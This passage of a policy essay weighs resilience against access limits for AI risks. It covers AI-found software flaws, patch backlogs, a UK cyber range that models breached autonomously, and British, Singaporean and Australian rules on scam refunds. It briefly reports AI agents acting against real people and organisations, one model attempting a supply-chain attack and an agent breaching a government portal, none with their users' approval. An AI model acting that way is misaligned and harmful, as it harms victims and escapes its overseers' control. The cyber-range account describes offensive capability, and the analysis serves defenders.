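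Limits on models could apply to biological design models and leave out general chatbots. NTI describes a safeguard for one such model. It checks a user's input before the model produces anything, and looks at structure instead of resemblance to a known sequence. This could catch some designs that an order check would miss. So far the safeguard works for one narrow purpose, and its developers regard it as a first step. It also helps only if it is in the model an attacker uses. Wittmann and colleagues made their altered toxins with open-source software, and adding a safeguard to a new release would not change the copies people already have.

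## Defending computer networks against AI-assisted hacking

AI models that people have already downloaded are as much a problem for defending against hacking as against toxins. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. Their critics think this will take too long, and also want to limit who can use the most capable models.

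### Resilience against nonproliferation

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. One protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Another builds the capacity that later policies will need, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. A third would be useful however AI develops, and includes incentives for software companies to use AI to look for flaws in their products. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on all three.

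The remaining measures are contentious. They include promoting competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

Open release conflicts directly with nonproliferation because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). Both a hospital's security staff and a criminal can then run the model without asking permission.

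Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce limits on access to capable models, because the methods for building them are widely known, training costs keep falling and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. They also think such limits create new weaknesses. If limits leave many products dependent on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. A country that relied on access limits would also have few other defenses if somebody leaked a model's weights.

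The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI's effects on employment have been slow, but disagrees with them about its dangers. He argues that AI develops risky abilities its own developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. They think an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

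By that standard they have little objection to companies voluntarily testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They object much more to licences for each new model and bans on open weights, and they ask supporters of limits to say where the limits would stop.

They also appeal to history. Controls on nuclear weapons were very costly, and worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material to control. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because encryption mainly protects people, whereas a model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and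 defenders.

Automated testing is the closer precedent for AI-assisted hacking. For years, programmers have used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what makes it crash. These tools find flaws far faster than unaided people can, and anyone can download them. Defenders got more out of them than attackers did because they had better access to the code. Kapoor and Narayanan expect much the same from AI. They acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, since 15-year-olds could for a time take down leading shopping websites, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.

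A fuzzer, however, reports a crash, and a person must then work out how to exploit it. If an AI model can also write the attack, break into the network and continue the attack from inside, it replaces human skills that fuzzers do not.

### Defences that work against any attacker

An intruder usually needs a software flaw, a stolen login or a setup mistake to break into a network. General defences remove these openings or limit what the intruder can reach through them.

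A patch changes a program to close a flaw. Once the owner installs it, no attacker can use that flaw, whether a teenager, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent. Fuzzing catches some flaws before the program goes on sale. A bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it, lets outsiders profit lawfully from what they find. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend bounties beyond technology companies' products.

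In older programming languages such as C, a program can read or write outside the part of the computer's memory set aside for it, and attackers use such errors to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust automatically block most of these errors, but an enormous amount of existing software is in the older languages and would have to be rewritten.

Separating networks limits the damage when other defences fail. If a company's payroll computers cannot connect to its research computers, an intruder who gets in by tricking a payroll clerk has to break in again to steal designs.

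Official advice on AI-assisted attacks consists almost entirely of measures like these. The British government recommended that businesses take the same steps as against traditional attacks, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls effective security controls the best line of defence as more flaws come to light. Britain's NCSC gives a reason for this in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals.

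### A hundred thousand flaws

Whether the old defences can keep up depends partly on how many flaws people find. Most publicly known flaws receive a CVE number in a shared international catalogue. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

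Forecasters did not expect the growth in catalogued software flaws. In June, an international association of incident response teams expected about 66,000 new CVE entries for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The same article attributes some of the growth to two organisations that issue entries, which had added old flaws that nobody had catalogued.

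Software companies are also issuing far more fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, which VulnCheck estimates at about 1.4 per cent, according to Cornelißen. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a stricter list of flaws it knows attackers are using, and Hackaday reports that only about 200 of this year's flaws were on it by mid-November. Both figures understate the eventual total, since attackers may start using a flaw months after its publication.

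VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI, or 1.3 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). The researcher, Patrick Garrity, concluded that the best models had so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but the figures stop at the end of June, before the strongest models of 2026 came out. Less reassuringly, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

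The situation may have changed since then. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

### Why finding can outrun fixing

Suppose the volunteers who maintain a widely used program can fix ten flaws a month and receive eight reports a month, so they keep up. Then researchers start using AI and send 40 reports a month, and the backlog grows by 30 a month. After six months, 180 flaws are waiting, and if the volunteers fix them in order, a flaw reported that day will wait 18 months.

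If F reports arrive each month and the team can fix a smaller number, R, the backlog after t months is (F − R) × t. Dividing the backlog by R gives the wait in months. The table shows the result for 40 reports a month.

| Fixes per month | Backlog after six months | Wait for a flaw reported then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 18 months |
| 20 | 120 | 6 months |
| 40 | 0 | No queue |

Doubling the team's speed cuts the wait by two-thirds, but the backlog still grows. The volunteers also have to read incorrect reports, which leaves less time for fixing and lowers R.

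The best-documented real backlog of unfixed flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. The project gives partners in industry and open-source software access to Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important programs. Anthropic reports some of the findings to open-source projects itself and tracks them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes the ledger as of 2 November. Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and had received reports of another 4,866 that they had not fixed. Anthropic had yet to report the other 193.

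*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger showed 202 fixes and 2,096 reports still waiting in early September. Over about two months, the number waiting rose by 2,770 while maintainers fixed 15. At 15 fixes every two months, maintainers would need about 54 years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities by the end of November. That was 412 more than four weeks earlier, although the total number of vulnerabilities had hardly changed. Either maintainers had started patching faster or Anthropic had confirmed earlier patches it had missed. At 412 a month, the remaining 4,458 would take about 11 months, so the 54-year figure should not be taken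 literally.

The ledger also leaves out much of Glasswing's work because it does not include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. A company that owns its code and employs the people who wrote it can fix flaws much faster than a few volunteers. Mozilla engineers used Anthropic's models to find 271 bugs in Firefox and fixed them all for a single release.

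Human checking limits how quickly reports reach maintainers. In October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then released a scanner that lets maintainers search their own code and check the results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a great many devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Having maintainers like Stenberg do the checking instead of Anthropic does not shorten the queue unless the reports get better.

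Maintainers can also rank reports by risk instead of handling them in order of arrival. If attackers use only 1.4 per cent of flaws, a team receiving 40 reports a month has to fix about one urgently every two months, which it can easily manage. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends ranking flaws by whether attackers are already using them, whether the affected machines are exposed, and how much damage an attack would do to the business.

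Defenders struggle to predict which flaw attackers will exploit next. Of the flaws that VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in the first half of 2026, about 23 per cent showed signs of use on or before the day they were published. The low share of flaws that are ever exploited may also depend on attackers' shortage of skilled labour. Turning a flaw into a working attack takes time, so attackers have chosen the few most worth exploiting. If AI greatly reduces that work, they may exploit many flaws that defenders can now sensibly patch later.

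One old practice has already changed for this reason. Researchers who report a flaw usually give the software's maker a deadline, after which they publish the flaw. Anthropic's deadline has been 90 days, based on the belief that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic now says that this is no longer true. The team behind OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control computers remotely, has several times seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then found independently.

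From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. A shorter deadline does not by itself increase the number of flaws a team can fix. If a team can fix ten a month and has 50 serious ones waiting, about 40 would be published unfixed. Anthropic says it will send a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, which would help more than the deadline.

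### Zero Energy

Besides exploiting flaws in code, an attacker has to get from one machine to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well they do this on simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

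AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

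The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate account systems for general staff, administrators and researchers, encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each computer for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the main administrator account in the research system. Nobody had planted a route for them to find. They formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

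The conditions partly favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network or responding. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. In other ways the test was harder than a real attack, because the models had no internet access and the small new network lacked the forgotten old machines that intruders often use.

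In AISI's test, a mistake in setting up a router let the models pretend that their connections came from inside the network, so they reached protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as describing this starting position as "assumed compromise". The test therefore does not show whether the models could have got past the outer defences as AISI designed them. It does show that a single mistake, of a kind real administrators also make, can expose protected systems. AISI plans to strengthen the network's separation and test the models from both outside and inside.

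Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC commonly finds. He advised organisations to patch within hours instead of days, take unnecessary systems off the internet, keep tested backups, and disconnect old machines that nobody can patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tools to protect the country "already exist" and that the urgency is new.

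This is close to what Sanders and Schneier wrote about lobbying and has the same weakness, the enforcement gap. But defenders can use the same models. In another exercise, AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

### What a head start is worth

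Limits on access are meant to give defenders time to do this work first. Glasswing is one example. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another, Anthropic's release of its newest model in November under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use the same underlying model as Mythos. Like a DNA supplier, Anthropic has to judge whether an applicant is genuine.

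These are companies' own choices, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose them. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, because they think the best closed models are at most a few months ahead of models anyone can use. AISI's measurements broadly support this estimate. AISI found in 2026 that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

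That forecast could be too early. AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability, and Astra came after a further jump.

Access limits are meant to give defenders time to build general defences, but somebody might steal a model before those defences are ready. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but not the most capable states. A thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards, and defenders would immediately lose their head start, at least over the thief. A company that relies on access limits therefore needs the general defences as well.

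The value of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix while it lasts, which is roughly its length in months multiplied by R. Five months at 412 fixes a month would clear about 2,060 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, fewer than half of those waiting. If maintainers could fix twice as many, five months would clear almost all of them. If they returned to fixing seven or eight a month, even a year's head start would clear fewer than 100. Access limits and resilience therefore depend on each other more than the argument between Thompson and his critics suggests.

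Restricting who can use a model also does little to stop an agent from attacking someone without its user's approval. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its tests. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal in June. An access rule would have approved the holders of these models. Patches and separated networks protect victims equally well whether or not anyone intended the attack, but developers still need to control their own agents.

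Outright bans on open-weight models would lengthen the head start, but schools and small companies that cannot afford the leading companies' services, or do not qualify for them, would lose tools for checking their own systems. Foreign developers could also keep publishing weights. The models AISI measured were Chinese, so a British or American ban would not have stopped their release.

### Software with fewer flaws

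The calculation so far assumes that AI raises F, the number of flaws people report. In the long run, better software lowers F because it has fewer flaws to report.

A mathematical proof can show that a program has some property on every input within stated limits, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step, so engineers do not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. This makes writing proofs a good task for AI. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), took 20 person-years.

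In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found. One proof, for a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size if they run one task at a time.

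That example also shows the method's limits. Somebody has to choose which property to prove, and the guarantee does not cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once. No proof about a library would have prevented the router mistake in Zero Energy, or would stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. The 123 libraries are also few compared with the 680 open-source projects in which Anthropic had found flaws. Still, this is the clearest case of AI helping defenders more than attackers, because a proof is no use to attackers, and defenders do not have to keep up with reports of a flaw that cannot occur.

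### Who does the work

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments are bad at putting the policies they recommend into practice. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and legislators to fund it. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the American government's accumulated procedures and the many people who can block a decision. They found no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides support. Limiting access is more tempting because a president can often do it alone and the burden falls on a few AI companies. They would still rather repair ordinary policymaking, since the next technology will need it too. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it gives little help to a hospital that has to defend itself in 2027.

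Some general rules have deadlines. In early November, attackers were using a flaw in OpenSSH that, on certain systems, let them log in to accounts with almost any sufficiently long password. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 9 November and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. The deadline applies regardless of who found the flaw or how attackers use it, but only to federal agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which have no such deadline and often have nobody who could meet one.

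Britain is preparing a broader rule that does not depend on whether an attacker used AI. According to ITPro, its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten requirements for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which could help the authorities warn others. The victim may need to act sooner, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than 16 hours.

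## Making banks repay victims of payment fraud

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal gets a bank customer to send money by lying about who will receive it or what it is for. Better software cannot protect a customer who logs in correctly and makes the payment. British banks already had to refund most victims of unauthorised fraud, in which a thief uses a stolen card or password, but they had no general duty to refund victims of APP fraud until October 2024.

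British banks and payment firms recorded 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025 and losses of £576.4 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the industry's trade association. About seven in ten cases were purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive and loses £671 on average. Investment scams made up 6 per cent of cases but 38 per cent of losses.

### What the bank can see

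Suppose three customers each send £5,000 to a fraudster. One has heard an AI clone of her son's voice begging for bail money. Another has a builder's invoice on which somebody has changed the account number. The third thinks he is paying for a visa for a woman he met online. In each case the bank sees the customer's usual phone, the correct passcode and a new payee. The fraudsters reached the customers by telephone, email or a dating site, so the bank cannot tell whether they used AI.

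The bank can still notice that £5,000 is unusual for this customer, or that the same account has received money from six strangers in a week. All three criminals need an account to receive the money, and they often use a mule, a person who lends or sells the use of an account. A firm that finds and closes mule accounts stops the fraud whether it relies on a cloned voice or a forged invoice.

### The British rule

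Many large banks had signed a voluntary code on refunds, but others had not. In 2023, code members refunded 68 per cent of what their customers lost to APP fraud. Other firms refunded 17 per cent, excluding one bank with its own guarantee. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, the British authority for payment networks.

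Since 7 October 2024 every firm has had to refund eligible victims, usually within five business days. The customer's own firm pays the refund and then recovers half from the firm that received the money. The duty stops at £85,000 a claim, so somebody who loses £200,000 may have to bear £115,000. Ramsey, in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, an article for the consumer group Which?, writes that the regulator first planned a cap of £415,000. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), the regulator chose the lower figure partly to protect payment firms' finances and estimated that it would still cover 99.8 per cent of cases in full.

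A firm may deduct up to £100 from each claim. It may refuse to repay a customer who, through gross negligence, ignored its warnings, reported the fraud late, withheld information or would not let it tell the police. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) limited the exception to these four circumstances. Firms cannot apply either rule to people whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

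The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that paid by Faster Payments, the near-instant British transfer system, or by CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. It excludes international transfers, transfers between two accounts at the same bank, and payments to a crypto exchange. The rule therefore applies whatever technology the fraudster used to deceive the victim, but only to certain types of payment.

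The theory is that firms will prevent more fraud if they bear its cost. Suppose a payment firm's accounts receive £2 million a year from scams, and spending £200,000 on monitoring would stop a quarter of this. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so monitoring would only have added to the firm's costs. Under the rule, if all the victims qualify, the firm owes half of the losses, or £1 million, and monitoring saves it £250,000.

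Splitting the cost weakens the incentive somewhat. The same monitoring saves the sending banks another £250,000, which the receiving firm has no financial reason to count. If the monitoring cost £400,000, it would be worthwhile for the firms as a group, but the receiving firm would not buy it alone. Charging the receiving firm the full cost would solve that problem, but the sending bank would lose its financial reason to warn the customer.

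### Refunds rose, and some fraud moved

Firms repaid £316 million between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Nearly a third of the 438,300 claims were ineligible. Frontier Economics, which counted many of the losses the rule excludes, found that the share repaid rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

Whether fraud fell depends on how scams are dated. Frontier Economics estimated that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower after the rule took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, but UK Finance reported that APP losses of all kinds rose by 19 per cent in 2025. Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the payment happened, and UK Finance by when the bank closed the claim. An investment scam from early 2024 whose victim complained a year later therefore counts towards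 UK Finance's total for 2025. When Frontier Economics dated its cases by claim and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

That explanation works less well for 2026. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year cases rose by 25 per cent and losses by 22 per cent, to £316 million. Losses to purchase scams rose by 24 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026). Buyers usually notice within weeks that their goods have not arrived, so few of these cases can date from before October 2024. Frontier Economics' data end in September 2025, so they cannot show whether the fall lasted.

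Fraudsters also had a reason to switch to routes that the rule does not cover. Attackers made a similar switch after airports introduced metal detectors. The table uses UK Finance's figures, dated by when banks closed each claim.

| Payment route | Lost in 2023 | Lost in 2025 | Covered by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | £380.2m | £460.9m | Mostly |
| CHAPS | £23.1m | £17.6m | Mostly |
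| International transfers | £25.9m | £69.6m | No |
| Transfers within one bank | £2.6m | £9.2m | No |
| BACS, a slower system for wages and bills | £27.9m | £19.1m | No |

International transfers are the clearest sign of switching, because losses on them had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023. The rise in losses on payments within a single bank looks large, but 2023 was an unusually low year, and the 2025 figure is still below the £10.6 million lost in 2020. Losses through BACS fell although the rule does not cover it, perhaps because slow payments are less useful to fraudsters. Frontier Economics also estimated that losses through crypto exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but these losses were already rising well before the rule.

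A switch to international transfers could cancel the whole benefit. Frontier Economics put firms' extra costs, mostly for fraud prevention, at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. It added £18 million for scams that take longer to come to light and that the rule had probably also prevented, which raises the gain to between £35 million and £47 million. If the rule caused all of the £39 million rise in consumers' losses on international transfers, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

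### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

The rule applied to every firm at once, so no similar firms were exempt to serve as a comparison. Frontier Economics' statistical test makes it very unlikely that the fall was random, but something other than the rule could have caused it. For example, banks were also extending a service that checks whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account.

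A fall of 21 per cent, or £73 million, implies that fraud dropped from about £348 million to £275 million. If fraud would otherwise have grown by 10 per cent, to £383 million, the rule prevented about £108 million. If fraud would have fallen by 10 per cent anyway, the rule prevented about £38 million, less than it cost the firms. Frontier Economics thinks growth was more likely, because people make more payments online and fraudsters have better AI tools. That is a reasonable guess, but comparing two periods cannot test it.

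Differences between firms are better evidence. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. As the theory predicts, firms with the most to lose from the rule improved most. Some of them would probably have improved anyway, since firms with unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average. One firm that had stayed out of the voluntary code told Frontier Economics in an interview that its new liability was "the main driver behind the investment" in fraud controls. The rule probably caused part of the fall, but the evidence doesn't show how large a part.

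### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, applies to phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks customers into giving away their login details and a criminal then empties the account. Banks and telecoms companies each have a short list of duties. For example, a bank must block high-risk actions for 12 hours after somebody activates a new digital security token, and a telecoms company must filter out text messages containing known scam links.

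A bank that failed in a duty bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

The attraction of this design is that companies can check in advance whether they comply. But the framework excludes payments that customers make themselves, and Singapore's police have reported that victims make the transfer in most scams. The country relies more on prevention in those cases. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who is about to pay a scammer and ignores warnings.

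Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 is broader. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, whatever method the scammer uses. The duties apply to an industry once a minister designates it, and the government chose banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media, as the first industries. Companies that break the rules can be fined more than A$50 million. Victims can claim compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

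Applying all three schemes to the same scam shows how they differ. Suppose a retired teacher sees a social media video in which a well-known financial journalist recommends a trading scheme. The video is a deepfake, a realistic imitation made with AI. A friendly "adviser" phones her, and she sends the equivalent of £30,000 to a domestic account at another bank. The table assumes that the Australian duties apply to every company involved.

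| What the companies did | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All met their duties | The two banks pay | She bears the loss | She bears the loss |
| Her bank ignored clear warning signs | The two banks pay | She bears the loss | Her bank owes compensation |
| The platform ignored reports about the video | The two banks pay | She bears the loss | The platform owes compensation |

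In Britain the banks would pay about £15,000 each and the platform would pay nothing. She would not have to show that anyone was at fault. In Australia she would first complain to the companies and then, if they refused, to an independent disputes body. That body would have to work out what each company should have done, which could take much longer than five business days, but the platform might have to pay.

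British banks would no longer have a duty to refund her if the adviser persuaded her to move the money through a crypto exchange. She could also run out of time, since she has only 13 months to claim. Frontier Economics cites a firm representing victims that found its investment cases took about 18 months on average to come to light. The firm's clients may have had unusually long or difficult cases, but British victims recovered only 48 per cent of their losses to investment scams in 2025, against 78 per cent for purchase scams.

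### The Hong Kong video call

None of these schemes is designed for a large company. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. According to the California committee's analysis of SB 1159, which cites the case as a warning, everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and the loss was $25.6 million. The fraudsters had made the fakes from public footage. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction, but was reassured by the call and made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.

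Little is public about how Arup approved payments, so outsiders can't tell which control failed. Many companies require a second person to approve large payments. That helps if the second person checks the request independently, but not if they were on the same call or trust the first employee. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million each. A single-payment limit higher than that would not have stopped them, but a weekly limit on the total sent to new payees could have stopped most of them.

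The most useful check is probably to call the finance chief back on a number already on file. The real finance chief would have denied knowing about the payments, however good the video was. The land registry in the forged-deed example does much the same by writing to a known address. A delay before the first payment to any new account would have given somebody time to make that call. These controls fail if the fraudster has also taken over the finance chief's telephone, or if staff skip them for an urgent or secret request, which is why fraudsters ask for urgency and secrecy.

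Software that detects deepfakes might have flagged the video, but it would not have caught the same request in a forged email, and its makers have to keep up with each new generator. Arup was vulnerable because its employee accepted a face on a screen as proof of identity, which was sensible until AI could imitate faces live or nearly live.

Cases like this one are rare in the British figures. In 2025 UK Finance recorded 197 cases of fraudsters impersonating a chief executive or other senior official, down from 461 in 2021, with total losses of £5.6 million. A single fraud the size of Arup's would have more than tripled that total. The fall suggests that ordinary controls have been effective so far, although the figures cover only payments that UK Finance's members reported. Victims recovered 20 per cent of their losses, partly because the refund rule does not protect larger companies.

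### Objections and replies

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that, when the regulator consulted on the rule in 2022, many in the industry replied that customers who expected a refund would take less care. So far there is little sign of this. Firms have rejected about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, and in January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers knew the rule existed, so it could hardly have made the others careless.

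Awareness may grow, however, and the rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness. Firms told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been reckless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. The stronger reply is that a refund does not undo all the harm of being deceived. In a survey, 85 per cent of victims described long-term effects, and many had lost a supposed partner as well as the money.

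Small firms worry about the cost. For most firms that Frontier Economics examined, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6 per cent. A new company with thin margins could struggle to absorb that, and one year of data cannot show whether the rule will discourage others from entering the market. But before the rule, firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their transactions, as those with the lowest. Victims and other banks were in effect paying for those firms' weak checks. The £85,000 cap is a better way to protect small firms than an exemption, which would give criminals a reason to open accounts at exempt firms.

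Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) complain that the rule does not stop scams. They are partly right, because sending firms recover only 16 per cent of the value of eligible claims, and criminals keep most of the rest. Refunds hurt criminals only if they lead firms to block more payments. Firms may now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours, which gives staff time to talk to the customer and the receiving firm time to freeze the account.

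Banks object most strongly to paying for frauds that begin elsewhere. UK Finance traces 66 per cent of cases in 2025 to online sources and 17 per cent to calls and texts, though online cases made up only 32 per cent of losses, and calls and texts 28 per cent. It wants marketplaces to verify sellers, and technology and telecoms companies to contribute financially. Banks would gain from this, but Which? (2026), a consumer group that usually argues with banks, also accuses companies such as Meta of letting fraudsters run rampant.

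A platform that pays nothing for fraud has the same weak incentive to prevent it that receiving firms had before 2024. Platforms could evidently do more. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts. One counterargument is that banks are still better placed to stop these scams, because every scam needs a payment and only some need an advert. It is also harder to establish where a scam began, since UK Finance's figures rely on what victims remember. These points justify keeping the banks' duty, but not leaving platforms without one. Australia's law shows that a legislature can impose both duties, though with more disputes about fault.

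AI may eventually undermine the British rule in another way, because the rule assumes that a person decided to pay. If customers let an AI agent shop for them and a fake seller deceives the agent, it is unclear whether the customer authorised the payment, and therefore which refund rules apply. According to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026), the Treasury asked in July 2026 how rules on consent and liability should adapt to such payments, in a consultation that closed on 6 October.

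## Deepfakes in elections and in sexual images

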